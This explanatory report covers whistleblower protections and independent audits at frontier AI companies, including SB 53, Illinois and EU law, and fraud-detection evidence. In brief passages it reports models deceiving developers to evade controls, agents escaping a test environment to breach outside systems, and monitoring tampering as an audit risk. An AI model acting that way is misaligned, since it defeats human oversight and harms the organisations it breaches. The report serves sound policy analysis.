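# Whistleblower protection and anti-retaliation policies at AI companies, and their role in independent audit

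## Whistleblowing and independent audit at AI companies: the background

Whistleblower protection at AI companies consists of the laws, company policies and contract terms that let workers report wrongdoing or danger at a developer of advanced AI without retaliation. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who makes such a report to someone who can act on it. The report is a protected disclosure if a law or policy forbids the employer to punish the worker for making it. In an independent audit, a body outside the company checks the company's claims about safety, or its compliance with a law or with its own rules. Whistleblower protection matters to audits because auditors see mostly what the company shows them, and staff know what else there is to examine.

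### Developers, safety frameworks and unreleased models

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Statutes define these developers by computing power. The threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train at least one model (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A "large" frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ operations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define the frontier by performance, as any system no more than a year behind the best. They argue that capabilities bear more directly on risk than computing power does.

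SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. These laws define "catastrophic" fairly precisely. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting on its own in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading human control.

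Some of these dangers arise before the public has anything to test. A developer can use a new model internally to write code or run experiments while it is still deciding whether to release it. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only, in which case tests of its public products would reveal little about them. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls is a reportable incident, and this can happen on the company's own servers with no customer involved. The staff who read the logs are in a position to notice it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls whistleblowers vital to identifying dangers from internal deployment.

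Without whistleblowers or independent audits, outsiders depend on what the company tells them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, since victims sometimes discover incidents themselves, but victims have also complained about how little they are told. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), after OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government health website, the government called the disclosure inadequate.

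### What workers report, and to whom

Internal whistleblowers report within the company, to a manager, a hotline, a named officer or a board member. External whistleblowers usually report to an authority such as a state attorney general or the European AI Office, which runs an online tool for this purpose. Going to a newspaper is also external whistleblowing, but the law protects it much less readily. Reports to an outside auditor are harder to classify because the company gives the auditor access and usually pays for the audit, but the auditor is not part of the company and may have no power to make it change anything.

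Reports also differ in what they allege. If a company fails to report an incident that California requires it to report within 15 days, a worker who reveals this is reporting lawbreaking. Other reports concern the company's own safety framework. Suppose the framework promises to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons before staff use it widely. If managers skip the test to meet a deadline, a worker who reveals this is making a noncompliance report, meaning that the company has broken its own framework, whether or not it has also broken a law. If the company runs the test as promised but a worker can see that it is too weak to catch anything, nobody has broken a rule, but the danger may be greater than in either of the other cases.

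Kodama and Chen explain that under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so skipping a test the framework requires would break both the law and company policy. A smaller developer that skipped such a test, or a large one that ignored an internal rule outside its framework, may have broken no law. Reports of a danger that breaks no rule are the hardest to substantiate, because the worker has to argue that the risk is real without a written rule to cite.

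### Retaliation

Retaliation is any harm that an employer does to a worker because of a report. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment as examples. Quiet exclusion from projects is also retaliation. Employers can also take legal action against people who have already left. Transformer recounts that after Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting it.

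AI companies also have their own means of deterring whistleblowers, most obviously equity. Their staff often take much of their pay in shares or options that vest (become the worker's property) over several years. At a company whose valuation is rising fast, the unvested part can be worth more than the salary. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, meaning the company can dismiss them without showing cause, and that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. That risk can discourage workers from speaking out even if nobody threatens them.

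Two other forms of retaliation are inferences from how the industry works, with less public evidence to support them. First, only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if one of them calls a worker untrustworthy, most of the other relevant employers may refuse to hire that person. Second, safety researchers need access to unreleased models to do their jobs. A manager who withdraws that access ends the research and cuts the researcher off from the evidence without dismissing anyone. The manager can also deny any ill intent, because companies have sound security reasons to restrict access.

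Even when a dismissal is undisputed, the reason for it may not be. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had allegedly shared information with an outside safety organisation. They said they had acted within the working norms of the time, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI accused them of violating clear policies on sensitive information and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The public statements do not settle which account is right, so colleagues deciding whether to speak up also have to guess.

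### What an outside auditor does

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its aim is to provide assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An auditor first needs a benchmark, which may be the developer's own framework, a law, or the industry's best practice. It then obtains material that the public cannot see, such as training records, test results, board minutes and the emails in which managers approved a release. It interviews staff about how procedures work in practice, compares all this with the company's claims, and writes a report, though outsiders may get only a redacted version.

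A model evaluation is narrower than an audit and measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. An audit may include evaluations, but it also covers whether the company ran those it promised, whether it reported the results honestly, and who decided to go ahead. A model can do well on every test while the company leaves its weights poorly guarded. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole organisation from one part.

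An internal audit can examine the same things as an external one, but the company's own employees carry it out. They often know more about the company than an outside auditor could learn in a few weeks. They also depend on the company for their pay and career prospects, so an internal auditor who has bad news to report is in much the same position as a whistleblower.

Nonprofit evaluators, government institutes and commercial firms share the outside work at present, though little of it yet amounts to an audit:

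- METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at the lowest of the four levels of assurance that they propose.
- The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. New York has since launched a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help the state review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.
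- Irregular, a commercial security firm, evaluated the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.

A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who belongs to an outside body but works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In its statement on the October dismissals, OpenAI said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and few looked at how a company governs risk. Developers took part voluntarily, and evaluators relied on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money, typically under confidential contracts. The paper concludes that frontier AI auditing in its full sense did not yet exist. Several of its authors work for bodies that evaluate AI models, including METR, and so have an interest in demand for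 auditing, although this conclusion is unflattering to their own field.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The campaign for whistleblower protection in AI took shape on 4 June 2024, when a group of current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Time counted thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

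The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold them to account. Broad confidentiality agreements made this harder. A few weeks earlier, it had emerged that OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not help enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

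Lawyers who spoke to the press that week largely agreed, though they differed on how little protection workers had. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Stephen Kohn, an attorney for whistleblowers, counted some 60 federal whistleblower laws, each covering a specific field, from meat safety to airlines. He thought that a "public policy exception" in about 45 states should still protect a worker with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even without an actual violation. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, saw little federal protection unless the worker could recast the concern as something like securities fraud. Both may be right, but a worker would have to take the risk before finding out which argument a court accepts.

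The letter called on companies to commit to four principles, which have fared unevenly since:

1. *No agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation through vested economic benefits.* SB 53 adopts a part of this: it forbids contracts that stop a covered employee, meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, which is narrower than a freedom to criticise.
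2. *A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.* SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous process with monthly updates to the person who reported, but that process is internal.
3. *A culture of open criticism, with freedom to raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stay safe.* The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to allow open communication and challenge of risk decisions inside the company.
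4. *No retaliation against staff who make confidential risk information public after other processes have failed.* The public is not among the recipients that SB 53 names, whereas the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which Kodama and Chen expected to apply to AI Act reports from August 2026, protects public disclosure on conditions not far from these.

On the last principle, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Companies have been slow to show whether their processes are adequate. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. About a year later, Anthropic was still preparing to publish its own. Transformer found that OpenAI's policy offered few specific protections and pointed out that the reporting channels ran through the legal team that would also have to defend the company.

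Outside audits began to shift from voluntary to mandatory in July 2026, when Illinois became the first US state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the first audits due from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Federal bills to require audits had not become law by late November (Tam, *United States*). The closest equivalent at the federal level was a voluntary pledge by six technology companies to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

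## Why an audit depends on staff who can speak freely

Auditors see mostly what the company shows them, so even a careful, honest audit can reach wrong conclusions if staff are afraid to talk.

### How the company shapes the evidence

Auditors request material from a company, and the company's own staff find it and hand it over. Staff can leave material out without lying. An engineer asked for every evaluation of a model may send the contents of the official folder and forget the test that a colleague ran on an earlier version. A manager who wants to hide a bad result can withhold it by calling it a draft. The auditor then chooses what to examine closely, but only from the material that staff provided.

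Outside investigators can face tight limits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that only one outside investigation took place after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions settled beforehand. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They could have answered all seven questions without learning whether a more important one had been left out.

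The company also often chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of an audit's findings, but they point out that an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. Other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor may struggle to stay below such a limit. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026.

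An auditor in this position has a reason not to ask about the missing folder. A specific tip from an employee weakens that reason, because the auditor cannot later claim ignorance.

In interviews, employees can give auditors information that documents leave out. For example, a signed release form may show that the safety lead approved a release, but auditors may have to learn from her that she had forty minutes to decide and had not seen the results.

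Staff can also volunteer information that nobody requested. An interviewer will not ask about a version of the model with its safeguards removed if no document mentions one, but a researcher who uses that version every day can bring it up.

Employees can contradict management. Auditors rely on representations, which are formal statements by company staff that something is true. If an employee tells the auditor that a representation is false, the auditor can check it. That possibility probably makes managers more careful about what they sign.

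### A simple model of detection

Suppose a company has broken one of the 20 commitments in its safety framework. The auditor has time to check 5, picks them at random, and always recognises a breach when checking the broken commitment. The chance of finding the breach is 5 in 20, or 25%.

Now suppose that ten employees know about the breach and that each of them tells the auditor with probability *p*, whatever the others do. All ten stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The audit misses the breach only if the sample misses it and everybody stays silent, so the chance of detection is

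1 − 0.75 × (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Chance that each employee speaks | Chance of at least one tip | Chance of detection, sample and tips together | The same, if half of all companies are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| 5% | 40% | 55% | 49% |
| 20% | 89% | 92% | 62% |

Employees in this model don't have to be especially brave to improve the audit. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of speaking, the audit finds about 55% of breaches instead of 25%. To reach 55% by sampling alone, an auditor would have to check 11 of the 20 items, and more than 18 to reach 92%.

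The second column also covers a worse case, in which the breach is not on the auditor's list. If the company has trained a model it never disclosed, checking more of the listed items will not reveal it. The auditor can then detect it only from tips, and the chances are 10%, 40% and 89%.

All of this assumes that the ten employees decide independently, but real colleagues have the same managers and lawyers, and they watch what happens to the first person who speaks. The last column of the table keeps the average willingness to speak the same but distributes it unevenly. In half of all companies nobody dares to speak, and in the other half each employee is twice as likely to speak. With an average of 20%, detection falls from 92% to 62%. At the silent companies, the chance of detection falls back to the auditor's own 25%. At the others, each employee speaks with probability 40%, which already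 makes a tip 99% certain, so their extra openness cannot make up for the silence elsewhere.

Retaliation readily creates a shared fear of speaking up, because one visible case changes how all employees judge the risk at once. Colleagues may well have seen OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 as such a case, whatever the company's reasons.

The number of people who know also matters. If only three employees know of the breach, and each has a 20% chance of speaking up, detection drops to 62% even with full independence. When an AI company restricts who knows about a sensitive project, it also reduces the number of possible witnesses.

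Suppose an investor initially thinks the company is equally likely to have one breach or none, and the audit then finds nothing. Under the model, if each of the ten employees would have spoken with probability 20%, the investor should lower the chance of a breach from 50% to about 7%. If that probability was 1%, the chance should fall only to about 40%. Two clean reports with identical wording can therefore deserve very different degrees of trust, so an auditor also needs some measure of whether the company's reporting system works.

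### Evidence from corporate fraud

The probabilities in the model are invented, and independent AI audits are too new to have a record of who finds which problems. There is a much longer record of who uncovers corporate fraud.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds, roughly ten times as many as external audits did.

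That comparison is unfair to the auditors, because financial auditors look mainly for errors large enough to mislead investors, while some 90% of the cases involved the theft or misuse of company assets, with a median loss of $100,000. The sample also includes only frauds that someone discovered and an examiner chose to submit. It leaves out frauds that stayed hidden because staff were afraid to report them, so the figures cannot show what share of all frauds tips catch.

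The report also found that whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went first to their direct supervisor (32%). Even after the fraud had come to light, external auditors heard about it in only 9% of cases. Some of these organisations may not have had an external auditor, but the findings suggest that a concern raised inside an AI company may not reach the people auditing it.

ACFE also found that organisations with a formal reporting mechanism, such as a hotline or web form, lost a median of $100,000 to fraud and took 11 months to detect it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for organisations without one. The reporting systems may have helped, but organisations that set them up may also be better run in other ways.

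A smaller study looked at frauds closer in scale to the misconduct that would worry an AI auditor. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They discarded the suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds, and read some 800 news articles about each to identify who first set its exposure in motion. They applied this test strictly, crediting the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* for Enron rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

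In 152 of the cases, the exposure came from outside the company's own governance. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, for 7%. Employees may secretly have tipped off some of the people who got the credit, so 17% could be an underestimate.

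Auditors exposed fewer frauds than either journalists or short sellers, even though they had regular access to inside information that those groups mostly lacked. Their incentives may explain this. Half of the auditors who revealed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with only about 15% when someone else revealed the fraud. The auditors who spoke up did not win significantly more new business to compensate. These results come from only about 16 cases, but they are consistent with the concern about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

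After a new US auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud in 2002, their share of fraud exposures rose from 6% to 24%. Enron's recent collapse may also have made them more vigilant.

Of the employees in the study who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. They had decided that speaking was worth the risk, so those who stayed silent may have expected even worse. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of public companies new protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it changed how often they exposed fraud.

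This finding suggests that a ban on retaliation is not enough, because a law can exist without changing each employee's willingness to speak, which is the number that matters in the model. Employees have to believe that the protection will work. However, the study covered only a couple of years after the Act and just 27 cases of employee whistleblowing in all, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

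Money seems to have made more of a difference. Under the False Claims Act, people who reveal fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such claims are most common in industries that bill the government heavily. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after controlling for how heavily an industry was regulated and how hierarchical its companies were.

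### Assurance levels and the role of whistleblowers

Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AI audits defines four AI Assurance Levels, which make explicit how much an auditor has to take on trust. Each level indicates how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and which kinds of error the audit has ruled out.

| Level | Typical length | Contact with staff | What can still escape the auditor |
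|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Interviews with anyone relevant, continuous access to internal communications on safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion or tampering with the monitoring |
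| 4, very high | Continuous | Short-notice inspections and interviews, bounties for whistleblowers | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet |

The authors recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very loosely, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4, the two highest, would cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. The authors thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

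For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to detect that a company has withheld or manipulated information, and whistleblowing is one of the methods they propose. Another is compute accounting, which tracks what a company's computing power was used for, so that a large hidden training run would leave a gap in the accounts. Auditors could also check random samples of logs and compare public documents with private ones. Employees would have protected whistleblowing channels and bounties for using them. At level 4, the bounties would reward people who reveal theft or unaccounted-for computing power.

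The proposal makes whistleblower protection sound like a refinement for the distant future, but it seems more important at the lower levels of audit. A level 3 auditor can read internal messages and examine any system, and so has other ways to discover what the company left out. A tip would be most useful to a level 1 auditor, who relies mainly on the company's statements and, according to the paper, cannot detect deliberate concealment. A protected channel to the auditor also needs none of the new technology that makes the higher levels infeasible for now.

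The paper proposes a partial remedy for missing evidence at any level. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing material would have counted against the company. Financial auditors have similar rules. However, the remedy only works if the auditor knows enough to ask for the material.

### Noisy tips and contested judgements

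Many tips will be wrong because employees misunderstand decisions made in other teams, exaggerate, or want revenge on a manager. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 29% of the employees who gave their names were also suing for wrongful dismissal. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had fired these employees for raising the alarm or the employees had raised it because they were fired.

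An unreliable tip can still be useful, however, because the auditor can check it. In the model above, an item picked at random has a 5% chance of being the one in breach. Even if only one tip in five is right, checking the item a tip points to is four times as likely to find the breach as checking a random one. Tips cause problems when they are so numerous or vague that sorting them leaves no time for other work, or when a false accusation harms someone before anyone has checked it.

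Some evidence also suggests that encouraging people to come forward need not produce many bad claims. Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare, where whistleblowers can earn large rewards, with other industries, and found that a smaller share of shareholder suits in healthcare were frivolous. Suits are a crude proxy for tips, since bringing one takes far more money and effort than filling in a web form.

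It is less clear how far the evidence from fraud applies to AI safety. Someone who fakes invoices has broken a rule, and the invoices prove it. But competent people, sometimes on the same team, disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, so an employee who tells the auditor that a release was reckless may only have been overruled in such a disagreement.

How well the findings on fraud apply depends on what the employee is reporting. They should apply reasonably well to reports of noncompliance, because whether a test required by the framework took place is a factual question, and there will usually be records. If the employee's complaint is that the test was too weak, the auditor has to assess the argument on its merits, and more tips won't settle it. Knowing about the disagreement is still useful to the auditor, particularly if the company has presented the decision as unanimous.

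AI audits may depend on employees even more than fraud detection does. In the cases that ACFE collected, about a third of tips came from outside the organisation, mostly from customers and suppliers. When a company uses a model only internally, there are no customers to notice problems. However, False Claims Act rewards do not cover safety warnings as such, so AI employees may lack the incentive that worked best in the fraud data.

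Aviation may be a better comparison than fraud, because aviation safety, like AI safety, involves technical judgement and rare disasters. Brundage and colleagues conclude from aviation and other safety-critical industries that near misses are often early signs of a later failure, and that safety reporting works only if it is structurally independent and protects people from retaliation. A near miss often leaves no damage for an outsider to find, so an auditor may hear of it only from somebody who was there.

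### Whether better access could replace tips

If auditors see too little, companies could give them more access. An auditor with full access to the models, logs and internal messages might not need staff to take the risk of speaking up.

Goyal and colleagues simulated three auditing tasks on a computer to test how much an auditor benefits from greater access to a model. In each task, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied its size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the model it could access. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the scores behind those answers and then the hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of the model's calculation.

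The results depended heavily on the task. In the first, the auditor estimated whether 1,650 small models treated two groups of people differently, and more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access did. Deeper access was decisive in the second task, where the auditor had to notice when a developer had secretly swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, and most of the benefit came from the first level of access to the hidden layers. When the models told kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, more access did not always help.

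So deeper access is valuable, especially when a company manipulates the evidence, although the manipulation test used small models built for the purpose, and a real developer would have more elaborate ways to cheat. But all three tasks gave the auditor a model and a question about it. Such access cannot reveal that the company has another model, or that someone cancelled a test after seeing the early results.

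Wider access to the company's records would help with some of that and reduce the need for tips. In the detection model, suppose better access lets the auditor check 10 items instead of 5. The chance of detection then rises from 32% to 55% if each employee speaks with probability 1%, but only from 92% to 95% if that probability is 20%. Access therefore helps most at companies where staff are afraid, which is a good reason to demand more of it there, although those companies may also be the least willing to grant it.

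An auditor with full access still has to decide what to read first, because a frontier developer produces far more messages, logs and test results than any team could examine. An employee who tells the auditor which week to look at can save months of work. An embedded evaluator is well placed to get such tips, provided that employees can give them without risking their jobs.

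## Working out which reports the law protects

No single law protects people who report dangers at AI companies. Several statutes each protect certain workers when they report certain things to certain recipients. An employee who tells California's attorney general about a skipped safety test may be safe, while her employer could lawfully dismiss her for telling an auditor exactly the same thing. Five questions help to work out whether a report is a protected disclosure:

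1. Who is reporting, and does the law cover that kind of worker?
2. What is the report about?
3. Who receives it?
4. How good a reason does the person need for believing it?
5. If the company retaliates, what can the person win, and who has to prove what?

A report has to satisfy questions 1 to 4 under the same statute. If it fails under one statute, another may still protect it, so the questions are worth repeating for each law that could apply.

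In the earlier example, managers skip a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, even though their company's safety framework requires it. Suppose the company is a large developer in California, and a safety evaluator, a software engineer and a contractor all find out.

### California's SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 as part of California's Labor Code. They protect covered employees, the staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives four kinds of such incident:

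- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes injury, death or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is injured or dies.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

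The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, but the engineer may not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a critique by a legal think tank, points out that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because the list includes stolen weights. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only the part that handles catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

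The contractor is in a worse position, because the Labor Code protects only employees. LawAI considers this a serious gap, since AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and to attack them to find weaknesses. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are really an employee. California law supports that argument by presuming that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, partly by showing that the work falls outside its usual business. But the rule has exceptions for many professional services, so a contractor could not be sure of being protected.

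Under section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency and incidents. She can also report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule.

California defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

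These thresholds exclude some serious dangers. LawAI notes that a danger to 49 people does not meet them, nor does one that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. A cyberattack of any size falls outside the definition if a person directs the model to carry it out. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to even one person. LawAI also worries that staff will stay silent because they cannot calculate how many people an unprecedented risk might hurt.

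The evaluator could report the skipped test as a danger or as a violation. To report a danger, she needs reason to think the model could help someone make a weapon, and she may lack it because the test was skipped. She can report a violation with only the promise in the published framework and good evidence that the test never took place.

The evaluator can report this kind of violation only at a large developer, because SB 53 does not require smaller ones to have a framework. At a smaller developer, she would have to show that the danger itself was catastrophic. On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue threshold for a large one. Other companies may have passed the computing threshold without announcing it, and the number has probably grown since.

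SB 53 protects reports to four recipients: the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The employee can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Telling a teammate who has no such authority is not protected. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies have to send their incident reports there. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the term may exclude members of Congress.

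When reporting to any of these recipients, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person in her position to the same conclusion. She can be wrong and still be protected. For an anonymous report through the company's internal channel, SB 53 requires only an honest, good-faith belief. If a colleague tells the evaluator that the test never happened and she believes him, she is acting in good faith, but she probably needs something more for reasonable cause, such as a release form with no test results attached.

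LawAI found that the difference between these standards may leave some employees unprotected. An employee can use the anonymous channel as the law intends, with an honest belief but little evidence, and still may have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes her.

Only large developers have to provide the anonymous channel. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The channel has to be "reasonable", but the statute doesn't define the term, and LawAI notes that a company could put its own legal team in charge. The statute also doesn't forbid the company from trying to find out who made a report. In the example, only a few people know about the skipped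 test, so managers might guess who reported it.

### Section 1102.5 and the rest of the staff

If the engineer is not a covered employee, he can turn to California's general whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation, or a public body conducting an investigation. Section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

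SB 53 made this older law much more useful at AI companies by turning many safety failures into legal violations. Its whistleblower section also expressly preserves other employees' right to use section 1102.5. LawAI concludes that any employee can now report a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, as in the example, or for making materially false statements about that framework. Employees can also report a developer that fails to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

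An employee who reports that the company hid an incident also reveals the incident. But an employee who expects an incident next month may have no violation to report yet, because the company has not missed a deadline. LawAI criticises SB 53 for this, since a warning before the incident would be more useful than a complaint after it.

Section 1102.5 also covers two situations that come up often in safety work. It expressly protects staff whose job is to report problems. It also protects employees who report a problem to a manager who already knows about it, perhaps because he was the one who skipped the test, as the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023). Section 1107.1 has no explicit rule on either point, but it would be strange for a court to exclude reports that employees make as part of their duties, since that section defines covered employees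 by those duties.

Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in an illegal activity. The engineer could therefore refuse to help write a public statement claiming that the test took place.

### Proving retaliation in California

Suppose the evaluator reports the skipped test to the attorney general in March and loses access to the model in April. In court, she first has to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor in the developer's decision. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have withdrawn her access anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

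This division of the burden matters because an AI company can nearly always give a plausible security reason for restricting access, and under section 1107.1 that is not enough. The company's case would be much stronger with evidence from before the report, such as a plan to reduce access for the whole team. Similar rules under section 1102.5 would help the engineer.

If the evaluator wins, the court can order the developer to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. She can also ask for a temporary order before the trial, for example to get her job back. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the order stays in force even if the company appeals. The court must also consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. A quick order might limit the fear that can silence a whole team after one dismissal, which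 a damages award two years later probably would not do.

State fines are a much weaker deterrent. LawAI notes that the Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower protections, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so it earns $10,000 in under eleven minutes. Any real deterrent has to come from the employee's own lawsuit, where damages could include lost pay and perhaps lost equity.

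### The EU's Whistleblowing Directive and Article 87

In the EU, the contractor would have much the same protection as the evaluator. The Whistleblowing Directive (Directive 2019/1937) sets minimum standards that each member state puts into national law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Before then, a worker had to connect the problem to another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection.

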